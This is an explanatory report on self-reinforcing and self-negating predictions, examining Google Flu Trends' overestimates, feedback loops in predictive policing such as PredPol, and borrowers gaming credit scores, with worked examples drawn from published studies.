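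Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) report in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. At the start of January 2012, the estimate was 2.86 percent, while the CDC's figure was 1.74 percent. The gap was much larger in the week of January 13, 2013, when the estimate was 10.56 percent and the CDC's figure was 4.52 percent.

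The same researchers also tested whether Google Flu Trends was more accurate than older CDC data. Its mean absolute error, the average size of its misses, was 0.486 percentage points. A model that used only CDC figures from earlier weeks and the time of year had an error of 0.311, and a model that combined those figures with Google's estimates had the lowest error, 0.232. Google's estimates therefore added useful information, but on their own they were less accurate than predictions based on CDC reports that were already several weeks old.

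In October 2013, Google announced a revision that reduced the influence of searches during heavy news coverage and gave each search its own weight. The new estimates were closer but still too high in 23 of the next season's first 31 weeks. A year later, in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014), the company announced a model that would use CDC data as the season went on. That model ran for one season. In *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), Google said it would stop publishing estimates and give its search data to the CDC and to research groups at Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital. Google told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect any lack of confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

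### High correlation, wrong amount of flu

Google and the CDC had judged the first model largely by its correlation with official figures. Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, regardless of their scale. If the true percentages in four weeks are 1, 2, 3 and 2, estimates of 2, 4, 6 and 4 have a perfect correlation of 1, even though each is double the true value.

Olson and colleagues found errors of this kind in both directions. They measured each outbreak's intensity by adding up the percentage points by which each week's flu visits exceeded the level expected without an epidemic. The table gives their national results, with R², the square of the correlation.

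| Outbreak | R² | Official intensity | Google's intensity | Google's as a share of official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 0.91 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Autumn 2009 | 0.98 | 59.2 | 43.8 | 74% |
| Winter 2012–13 | 0.90 | 27.3 | 73.2 | 268% |

An operator looking only at R² would have seen little difference between a model that missed an outbreak almost entirely and one that estimated it at nearly three times its actual size. R² can also be unstable over short periods. Cook and colleagues calculated a correlation of only 0.29 for the first pandemic wave when they included four earlier weeks and left out the two weeks with the heaviest news coverage.

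Google's engineers knew that correlation was not the only measure that mattered, and wrote in *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013) that they cared most about when a flu season started and peaked, and less about its size. But the service was failing on timing too. Olson and colleagues applied a common statistical threshold for an epidemic and found that Google's estimates crossed it eight weeks before the official figures did in both 2011–12 and 2012–13. The first of these early crossings came a year before the error that made the news.

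### Overfitting, news coverage or Google's own changes?

Overfitting means fitting a model to coincidences in its training data. With 50 million candidate searches, some were bound to match the flu figures by chance. The risk was greater than it would have been with 1,152 independent data points, because the data covered only four winters and flu tends to reach all nine regions at around the same time. Any search that peaked every winter could therefore look like a flu search. "Oscar nominations" ranked 81st, and searches about high school basketball were also in the top 100. None of the final 45 searches was so plainly irrelevant, but a search about bronchitis can also rise and fall with the season more closely than with flu.

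Overfitting explains the 2009 error well. The pandemic began in spring, and the data Google had held back for testing came from another ordinary winter, so it could not have exposed the problem. Overfitting explains the later errors less well. Google had fitted the second model to an out-of-season outbreak as well as to ordinary winters, and there is no obvious reason why chance correlations would have pushed its estimates up for two years in a row.

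Copeland and colleagues blame the 2012–13 error on news coverage, which they think led worried people to search for flu. The system had a filter for sudden spikes in searches, but Google had designed it for news stories whose effects lasted three to seven days. That winter, searches stayed high all season. The engineers also found that refitting the old type of model to data up to 2012 would have lowered the estimated January peak only from 10.56 to 8.21 percent, while a method that gave each search its own weight would have lowered it to 5.82 percent. This suggests that a limited group of searches caused much of the error, as one would expect if news had driven up some searches more than others.

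Lazer and colleagues doubt that news was the main cause. They point out that the 2009 model worked during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic, which probably received at least as much coverage. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was built with data from the bird flu winter and the first months of swine flu, so it should work for those periods. They also note that Google's chart of news coverage and errors seems to include no news data from before mid-2010, so it leaves out both scares. Their best argument is that the estimate was already about 65 percent too high in January 2012, without any comparable wave of news. Google had paid little attention to that error because it came to only 1.1 percentage points, as flu was rare at the time.

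The remaining suspect is Google's search engine. In June 2011, Google reported that its results pages now suggested related searches, and in February 2012 that they now listed possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever or cough. Suppose 1,000 people look up flu in a given week, and half of them then click on a suggested search for flu treatments. Google records 1,500 flu searches instead of 1,000, and the estimate rises by about half although nobody else is ill. Lazer and colleagues argue that such changes were at least part of the cause. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors, and the first change came two months before the long run of overestimates. (The second came too late to explain January 2012.)

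This evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the list of searches in its model, so nobody outside the company could check which of them had surged. News coverage and the search engine probably both contributed. In either case, a given number of flu searches no longer corresponded to the same amount of flu, but the model still used the old conversion from searches to illness.

### Did the estimates change the searches?

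The case would count as performative prediction only if the model or its estimates had influenced the searches or the illness. Copeland and colleagues describe one such incident. When the service launched in 2008, the *New York Times* printed one of the searches that the model used, and Google immediately saw more people make that search, so the company kept the rest of the list secret. But the increase came from publicity about the model's inputs, not from the flu estimates.

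A larger loop was possible, in which a high estimate could make headlines, the headlines could prompt healthy people to look up flu, and their searches could raise the next estimate. Ginsberg and colleagues even suggested that health officials might respond to an early rise by "raising local media awareness". None of the evaluations measured this loop. Measuring it would require comparing places or weeks with and without a published estimate. Google's engineers made the changes to the search engine to improve search, and presumably would have made them if the flu service had never existed. In the notation of the previous section, D(θ) would have been nearly the same whichever θ Google had deployed.

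Forecasts of future illness are more likely to be self-negating than estimates of current illness, because people who hear them can still get vaccinated or stay at home. Ben Taieb and Taylor list this "prophet dilemma" among the field's difficulties in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*. Google Flu Trends was less exposed to it because it estimated the current week's flu, which people could no longer prevent.

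### A correctable error

Outside events had caused most of the shift, so adjusting the model to recent data could work without causing another one. The CDC's independent weekly counts of doctor visits gave Google the data to do this. But according to Stefansen, Google used CDC figures only to train the model, then let it run through the season and evaluated it at the end. He also writes that Google retrained the model once a year, but he, Copeland and other colleagues had earlier written that Google had not updated it annually because the 2009 version was doing well.

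The errors followed patterns that a weekly check would have revealed. They were autocorrelated, meaning that one week's error helped to predict the next. If the estimate had been two points too high for three weeks, it would probably be about two points too high again. The size and direction of the errors also varied with the time of year. A model that uses all the available information leaves errors with no such patterns. At least one outsider saw the problem as it happened. A chart by Winstein (2013), *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, used data up to January 26 and already showed a gap of 6.3 points.

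Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, showed how little it would have taken to fix this. They kept Google's week-to-week change and took the level from the CDC:

new estimate = last week's CDC figure × (1 + 0.65 × relative change in Google's estimate).

If the CDC reported 4 percent last week and Google's estimate has since risen from 8 to 10 percent, a relative change of 0.25, the corrected estimate is 4 × (1 + 0.65 × 0.25), or about 4.7 percent. With this correction, the 2012–13 peak comes out at 5.9 percent, close to the official peak of 6.1. The sum of squared errors from 2010 to 2013 falls from 177.4 to 12.1. Repeating last week's CDC figure gives 17.0, so most of the improvement comes from the official data and the rest from searches. Martin and colleagues also estimated the multiplier from 2010–12 data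 alone and got 0.66 instead of 0.65, so Google could have made the correction before the winter of 2012–13. After Google revised its model in 2013, the best multiplier became 1.1, so the correction needs regular checking.

The best-known defence of the service is *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019). Earlier critics had compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, which take weeks to complete because some clinics report late. Health officials have to act on the first, incomplete figures, which also contain errors, so Kandula and Shaman measured both sources against the final figures. Leaving out 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the first official figures (0.364 against 0.143). Because the errors are squared, this corresponds to typical errors about 1.6 times as large. In 2012–13, Google's mean squared error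 was 33 times as large as that of the first official figures.

They then corrected each estimate with a standard machine-learning method that used recent CDC figures and Google estimates. This cut the squared error by 44 percent, again excluding 2012–13. For that winter, their abstract gives a reduction of 80 percent, but the errors in their results (5.753 before correction and 0.617 after) work out to 89 percent. Adding the corrected estimates to a forecasting model reduced the squared error of its forecasts one to four weeks ahead by about a fifth.

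Kandula and Shaman conclude that critics judged the service against goals it was never designed to meet, since Google had always presented it as a supplement to official surveillance. Their results support using search data in that role, but give less support to the service as Google ran it, because its squared error was larger than that of the incomplete official figures in all six seasons. Google's estimates arrived about a week before those figures, but the latest available official figure could be used unchanged as a forecast just as early. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) found in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that this much simpler method was more accurate than Google Flu Trends.

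### Search-based flu estimates since then

Researchers still estimate flu from searches, now mostly with Google Trends, a public tool that shows the relative popularity of a search on a scale from 0 to 100. Google continues to change how it collects this data. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, list changes in 2011, 2016 and 2022. They also found an unannounced change in early 2024, when the number of zeros in their flu data rose by 40 percent. Google Trends shows a zero when so few people make a search that reporting it could risk their privacy, so a new zero doesn't necessarily mean that interest has fallen.

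Djorno and colleagues tested the search data by forecasting past US flu hospitalisations one week ahead. Adding the raw data to a standard forecasting model made its forecasts worse. They then combined rare searches into groups, smoothed out random variation and removed long-term trends. The cleaned data improved the model's accuracy by 58 percent nationally and 24 percent at the state level, compared with using no search data.

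Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from pandemics*, tried to separate searches by sick people from searches by worried or curious ones. They used the 2009 pandemic because the first burst of public attention faded while the illness returned in a second wave. They sorted 42 flu-related searches by how their popularity changed over those months. One group peaked early and faded, as attention did, while another group, of nine searches, rose again with the second wave. In tests on later flu seasons, models using only those nine usually matched or beat models using all 42, and their accuracy varied less from season to season. The nine-search models also beat models using most random sets of nine, so the improvement was not due only to using fewer searches.

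Even unprocessed search data can track the course of an outbreak. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* compared searches in England in the winter of 2023–24 with a symptom survey of the general population, which does not depend on who sees a doctor. The peaks matched in number, timing and shape, and the two series grew at similar rates. But they were on different scales, so the searches could show that illness was rising but not how many people were ill.

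## Does predictive policing produce its own evidence?

Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. PredPol, the best-known product, ranked small areas of a city by risk so that officers could patrol the riskiest ones. Google could have checked its flu estimates every week against independent counts of doctor visits, but no police force has an independent count of crimes. Police records include only the incidents police know about, and they know about some of those only because officers were there. A forecast that sends officers to a street can therefore lead to records that seem to confirm it.

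In simulations, this loop can send every patrol to one area if the records contain only incidents that officers found themselves. It is much weaker if residents report most of the incidents. The main field studies have not traced a complete loop in a working system. They suggest that forecasts of crimes such as burglary are slightly self-negating, because patrols prevent some of the predicted crimes.

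### How PredPol scored places

PredPol's founders adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the formula. The software divides a police district into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and estimates a crime rate for each:

rate = μ + the sum of θω e^(−ωt) over the box's past incidents,

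where t is the number of days since each incident. μ is the box's background rate, estimated from the past year of records. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is the speed at which this effect fades.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1. The day after a burglary, the second term adds 0.027, so the box's rate is almost four times its usual level. A month later, the addition has shrunk to 0.0015. The burglary also raises μ slightly while it stays in the one-year window. Each day the software refitted the model and put the 20 boxes with the highest rates on a map, and officers patrolled those boxes when they had no calls to answer.

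The formula used only the time, place and type of each incident. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of incident that the formula treats alike. Residents report some incidents, such as car thefts, regardless of where police patrol. Officers discover others on patrol, so these are recorded only in places where officers go. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report about 80 percent of recorded crimes, and police on the scene report about 6 percent. These shares vary by type of crime. Drug possession, for example, has no victim to call the police, so officers discover most of the cases they record.

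### A simulation of drug policing in Oakland

Drug crime is also one of the few offences for which researchers have data from a source other than the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents as in the areas outside them.

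Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 to see which squares it would have flagged. Black residents would have been in a flagged square at about twice the rate of white residents, although drug use in the two groups was about the same according to the survey. The algorithm reproduced a pattern already in the records, without any feedback loop.

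Lum and Isaac added the feedback loop in a second simulation. Each time the algorithm flagged a square, they increased the number of crimes observed there by 20 percent and fed the extra crimes back into the model. The gap between the predicted rates in flagged squares and elsewhere then kept widening, compared with a run without the extra crimes. This confirms that the algorithm does not correct for additional patrols. The strength of the loop in practice remains unknown because they chose the 20 percent figure themselves.

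Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live doesn't show where drug crimes happen. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum and Isaac reply that about 65 percent of the incidents in the records involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. Users' addresses are still a poor guide to where the other third or so of the incidents, mainly dealing, took place. Lum and Isaac also point out that the second simulation does not depend on the map, since extra discoveries would distort even records that were accurate to begin with.

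### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. The aim is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime. An urn contains one red ball for each recorded incident in A and one black ball for each in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

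Suppose an officer has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime on any day in either area, but 70 percent of the balls are red. In 1,000 days, the officer spends about 700 in A, finding 70 crimes, and 300 in B, finding 30. The new records are 70 percent red, like the old ones, so they seem to confirm the split even though the correct one is 50:50. The same would happen with any other split. In the terms of performative prediction, every split is stable because the feedback strength is exactly 1, meaning that each percentage point added to A's share of patrols adds a percentage point to its share of the records.

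Chance and the starting records determine where the share settles. This is a Pólya urn, and its long-run share of red balls follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. With 609 red and 379 black balls, the share starts at 62 percent and would almost certainly end up between 57 and 66 percent. The police would keep patrolling A more than B forever because of a difference in the old records, and new data would not correct this.

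The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. If the chance of discovering a crime is 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, B's correct share of patrols is 11/21, or 52.4 percent. When patrols are evenly split, B produces 52.4 percent of the new records. But once B gets 52.4 percent of the patrols, it produces 54.8 percent of the new records, because it now has both the higher rate and more patrols. B's share of new records keeps exceeding its share of patrols until A gets no patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn reaches this limit with probability 1.

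The limit may be far off when the rates are so close. Starting from an even split, B's records would have to grow about 31-billion-fold before they made up 90 percent of the basic urn. Discarding old records, as PredPol did after a year, makes the shift much faster because new records then make up more of the total.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, giving every ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing in each round. They compared the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, which had 609 and 379 incidents respectively. Estimated drug use in these areas was 3.69 and 2.82 incidents per day, so the top area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share rose to 100 percent.

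### When residents report crimes too

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in from both areas every day. In the mixed version of the urn, both areas add their reported incidents to the records, and the patrolled area also adds its discovered incidents. If x is the top area's share of patrols and the two kinds of incident have equal weight, new records from the top area are proportional to 3.69 × (1 + x), and those from the second area to 2.82 × (2 − x).

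If the police start with the correct share, x = 0.567, the top area produces 58.9 percent of the new records. The patrols follow the records, which raises the figure again, but by less each time. It stops rising where the share of records equals the share of patrols:

x = 3.69(1 + x) / [3.69(1 + x) + 2.82(2 − x)].

The solution is x = 0.599, so the top area gets 59.9 percent of the patrols. Its excess is about 3 percentage points instead of 43.

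Discovered incidents often have little weight, and the distortion is then small. If officers on patrol supplied 6 percent of the records, the same model would settle at 57.1 percent, less than half a point from the correct share. For burglary or car theft, this loop alone would be hard to notice. Ensign and colleagues are more pessimistic about this case, because they argue that the distortion is negligible only if discovered incidents have little weight or if crime rates hardly differ. They add that forecasts are of little use when rates hardly differ.

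That figure is based on the assumption that residents of both areas report the same proportion of crimes. According to federal figures cited by The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet, Americans reported only 40 percent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes to the police in 2020, and white victims of violent crime were less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims. A model trained on such reports would underestimate crime in some places even without any feedback from patrols. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, districts where victims seldom reported crimes got fewer predicted hotspots than their crime rates warranted.

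### Repairing the records

Suppose that A gets 90 percent of the patrols and that an officer in either area has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime on a given day. In 1,000 days, the police record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding each discovered incident with a probability equal to its area's share of the patrols. The police drop 90 percent of the incidents from A and 10 percent of those from B, which leaves nine from each. In the urn, the officer does this by drawing a second ball after discovering a crime and adding a new ball only if the second ball is the other colour.

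The repair also works when crime rates differ. If λA and λB are the rates and x is A's share of the patrols, the incidents that remain are proportional to

x × λA × (1 − x) in A, and (1 − x) × λB × x in B.

Both expressions contain the factor x(1 − x), so the ratio of the records is λA to λB no matter how the police divide their time. Incidents that residents report don't need this filter.

Inverse-probability weighting achieves the same thing without discarding data. It weights each incident by 1 divided by the probability that the police were there to see it. The 90 incidents in A become 90/0.9 = 100, and the 10 in B become 10/0.1 = 100. Horvitz and Thompson introduced this kind of estimate in 1952 for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others, and Ensign and colleagues describe their correction as a variant of it.

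They also tested the repair on PredPol's algorithm by filtering the incidents before feeding them to the model. Without the filter, the forecasts differed widely from one simulated year to the next and did not settle on the correct share. They did not all go to 100 percent, though, so the basic urn exaggerates what the actual algorithm does. With the filter, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct share.

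Both methods require every area to have some chance of a patrol. If a map shows only the 20 highest-scoring boxes, the other boxes get none of these patrols, and weighting cannot produce an estimate for them. An area that officers visit one day in 100 is also a problem, because each incident there counts as 100 and the estimate jumps whenever one occurs. The founder of HunchLab, a competitor of PredPol, told The Markup that his company evened out the number of predictions among neighbourhoods, which helps.

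Neither method corrects for what officers do once they arrive. If they search more people in A than in B, they will discover more crime per patrol in A, and the corrected records will still overstate A's share of crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discoveries and reports do not reflect true crime rates.

### Is the software worse than a map?

Police used maps of past crime long before they bought forecasting software, and these maps can start the same loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes were densest. The study simulated 300 days of patrols using Baltimore's crime records. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime there, and in half of the eight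 scenarios residents also reported 40 percent of crimes.

On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios and spread patrols most evenly among neighbourhoods in six. But with PredPol, inequality between neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight scenarios, compared with six for maps based on the past month and three for maps based on a longer history. PredPol's early lead therefore shrank, and a longer simulation might have reversed the ranking.

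The direction of the drift depended on which crime records the researchers used. With only aggravated assaults, PredPol increasingly sent officers to Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes, it mostly shifted patrols towards white ones. The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. It also leaves out deterrence, an important omission because deterrence works against the feedback loop.

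### The Los Angeles trials

PredPol's developers tested their algorithm with the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded the company, and three others served on its board of advisors. Every day, the algorithm and a crime analyst each produced a map of 20 boxes per shift, and a random draw decided which map the officers received. Neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds of map. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

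Mohler and colleagues estimated that 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes prevented about one crime. At average patrol levels, this meant 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a police division that would otherwise have had 58, a reduction of 7.4 percent. The estimate for the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant.

The random draw determined the map but not how long officers spent in the boxes. Officers patrolled the boxes between calls, so they had less time to do so on days with more crime. Part of the association may therefore reflect the effect of crime on patrols. The algorithm's advantage over the analysts is also uncertain. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime-prevention programmes, describes it as statistically significant. But Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*,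 write that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

Data from one division allow a direct comparison between forecasts that officers acted on and forecasts they never saw. On days when officers had the analyst's map, 46 of 986 crimes (4.7 percent) occurred in the algorithm's boxes. On days when they had the algorithm's map, 38 of 981 (3.9 percent) did. A self-negating forecast would produce a drop like this, because patrols would prevent some of the predicted crimes. But with so few crimes in the boxes, the drop could also easily be chance.

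The trials could not have revealed a loop that builds up slowly, because the algorithm learned from the crimes recorded every day, whether officers had used its map or the analysts'. Any distortion in the records would have affected both kinds of day. However, the algorithm sent officers back to the same places much more than the analysts did. After 30 days, 62 percent of its boxes were still on the map, compared with 3 percent of the analysts' boxes.

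Brantingham and colleagues later examined arrests from the same trials. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's map and days when they did not. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when officers used the algorithm's map, but its boxes also contained more crime. The ratio of arrests to crimes was about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in the third.

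This is evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that either kind of map led to fair arrests. They had no comparable data on stops and searches. They add that pessimism may be warranted if a department bases its forecasts on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. In a model trained on arrests, for example, the doubling of arrests would have raised the scores of the boxes that officers had just patrolled.

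### A loop that changes direction

The best evidence on how patrols affect the records comes from *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri 2023), an economist's study of PredPol in a large American jurisdiction that took part on condition of anonymity. On November 20, 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes behind its forecasts, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old boxes but showed them to no one. Jabri compared the boxes officers received before the change with those they would have received after it under the old forecasts.

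Putting a box on the officers' map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, and Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved nearby. Recorded traffic incidents seem to have increased, though the evidence is weaker. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. Patrols deter robberies and car thefts, so a model trained on those crimes will give a patrolled box a lower score the next time. A model trained on traffic offences would give it a higher score, because patrols uncover them. This jurisdiction did not include traffic incidents in its forecasts, so the self-fulfilling loop was possible there but not complete.

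Self-negating forecasts can mislead a department too. If patrols prevent crime on a street, its risk score falls, the officers leave and the crime may return. Mohler and colleagues suggest including patrol times and locations in future models, much as a bank might include the interest rate in a model of default.

Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial disparities in arrests, which Brantingham and colleagues had not found in Los Angeles. The disparity widened for serious violent crime because arrests of white people fell, and arrests of Black people for traffic incidents may have risen. The two studies' findings are compatible because Brantingham and colleagues compared the algorithm's patrols with analyst-directed patrols, while Jabri compared boxes on the officers' map with similar boxes left off it.

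### Six million predictions

In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had made for 38 American police agencies and left on an unsecured server. Neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents received more predictions. Most white residents lived in areas with fewer predictions than the median in 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, but most Black residents did in only four. Some neighbourhoods received more than 11,000 predictions in about two years.

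The predictions show where the software would have sent officers, but not whether they went. Only one agency supplied more than a few days of data on whether they did, and those data were sparse. In the 11 places that released arrest records, The Markup found that the arrest rate in predicted areas was the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day. Officers may have ignored the map, or they may have been patrolling those areas anyway. In either case, the software can't have had much influence on daily arrests, so it could not have produced its own evidence through them.

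An unequal map does not prove that the software caused the inequality, either. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tracked the phones of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. Officers spent 0.36 percent more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point in its share of Black residents, and a disparity remained after the researchers controlled for crime-driven demand for policing. Patrols this uneven could skew the records that any forecasting model starts from.

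PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the company used crimes "as reported to the police by the victims themselves". He said it advised agencies not to predict offences that lack a clear victim and involve officers' discretion, such as drug crimes. As a description of how PredPol was meant to work, this is a reasonable answer to the Oakland simulation, because the feedback loop is weak for crimes that victims report. But four agencies had used the software to predict drug crimes, and the police chief of one of them, Piscataway in New Jersey, did not recall receiving that advice. Experts and police also told The Markup that the data feeds included officers' own reports as well as the public's.

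In a 2018 paper, PredPol's founders estimated that its forecasts would have exposed Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They also acknowledged that such algorithms could create a feedback loop by focusing on places that already had police attention. They devised a version that spread patrols more evenly but was somewhat less accurate. MacDonald said that the company did not adopt it because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

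### Use and rules in 2025 and 2026

Most of the 13 agencies that replied to The Markup in 2021 said they no longer used PredPol, but forecasting has continued in other forms. *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), from the US think tank R Street Institute, distinguishes systems that forecast places from systems that forecast people. The institute regards place-based forecasting at its best as an extension of hot-spot policing, which has strong evidence behind it, and describes the results of other applications as more mixed.

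Some recent American systems single out individuals. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that the US Border Patrol scans licence-plate reader records for driving patterns that its software classes as suspicious, and flags the vehicles for stops. In September 2026, Techdirt relayed a report by 404 Media that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Such systems are more exposed to the feedback loop than PredPol was, because people rarely report contraband in a stranger's car, so nearly all the evidence comes from the searches. If the agency trained its software on the results, the training data would include few drivers the software had not flagged.

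Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, so it would not have applied to PredPol. In June, Watford (2026) reported in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* that US police use of AI of all kinds has grown faster than the rules for it. At the end of November, New York's lawmakers were still considering how much oversight to require, according to Wooten (2026) in *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*.

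## What happens to credit scores when borrowers and lenders act on them?

A credit score predicts how likely a person is to repay a loan. Feedback should be easier to detect in credit than in policing, because lenders find out whether their borrowers repay, while police seldom learn about unreported crimes. The link between score and repayment can still change if borrowers alter the behaviour that the score measures or lenders stop checking what it leaves out. Lenders also don't learn whether the people they reject would have repaid.

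In a field experiment in Kenya, people gamed a scoring rule once they knew how it worked, which raised the rule's error by about a quarter. In American mortgage lending, lenders' behaviour made models that predict default fail. Trials that varied interest rates at random suggest that a higher rate causes some defaults, but too few to make predictions of default fully self-fulfilling.

### How borrowers respond to a score

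Theorists assume that people weigh the value of a better prediction against the effort of changing their features. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) describes the two usual versions of this assumption. In the first, people value any improvement in their score, for example because it lowers their interest rate; in the second, they value only approval. Under the second version, if approval is worth $100 to applicants and they value the effort of gaining each extra point at $5, only those up to 20 points below the cutoff will try to raise their scores.

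For the version in which every improvement counts, suppose a model puts weight θ on a feature such as the share of a credit limit in use. Lowering the feature by an amount d improves the borrower's score by θd. Assume that the change costs d²/2ε, so that large changes are disproportionately expensive. The borrower keeps going until the next small change would cost as much as it gains, which happens at d = εθ. The best response is therefore

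new feature = old feature − εθ.

A large ε means that features are easy to change. The same ε is the sensitivity in the convergence theorem, because it determines how much the data shift when the model's weights change.

Perdomo and colleagues used this formula to simulate borrowers who game a score. They started with real credit records of 18,357 people, taken from a competition on the website Kaggle, and chose the sample so that 45 percent had defaulted. The simulated borrowers could change three of the ten features: the share of their credit in use, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. They assumed that these changes did not affect who defaulted. In each round, the lender refitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and the borrowers responded to the new weights.

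Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. Of the values tested, only 0.01 was low enough for the theorem to guarantee convergence. The simulation also included a slower form of retraining that adjusts the weights by one small step per round. None of the tested values met the theorem's condition for that method, yet it still converged when ε was small. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary, at least for these data.

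The simulated borrowers all find it equally hard to change their features, so they all change a given feature by the same amount. This lowers everyone's predicted log-odds of default by ε times the sum of the squared weights on the three features. If the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and ε were 1, the log-odds would fall by 0.35, and a borrower with a 20 percent risk would appear to have a 15 percent risk. The ranking of borrowers would not change, so discrimination would stay the same while calibration got worse. A lender who knew the size of the drop could correct the predictions by adding 0.35 back to every borrower's log-odds. This correction fails if some borrowers can game the score more easily than others, because the ranking then changes too.

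Borrowers can respond to a credit score by gaming it or by becoming better able to repay. Podimata distinguishes features that affect the outcome from features that are only correlated with it. Opening another credit card to raise a score does not make a borrower better able to repay, but paying off debts might. A lender would want to discourage the first response and encourage the second, but cannot use a model fitted to past loans to distinguish them.

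### A field experiment in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow through smartphone apps that set loan limits based on how people use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) retells the case of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, adds that several lenders restricted their lending after such attacks.

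Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitated these products and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations kept them from making loans, so the app paid people according to what their phone use suggested about them. One offer promised up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about US$10) to anyone whose phone use looked like that of a high earner. The experiment therefore tested gaming for real money, but it involved no loans and has no data on default.

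The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The model of behaviour was the same as above, except that each behaviour had its own cost *c* and people wanted to increase whatever the rule rewarded:

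new behaviour = usual behaviour + reward per action / *c*.

The estimated cost was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so a reward of half a cent per action would produce about 14 extra texts a week but only one extra call. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to game the rule also found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

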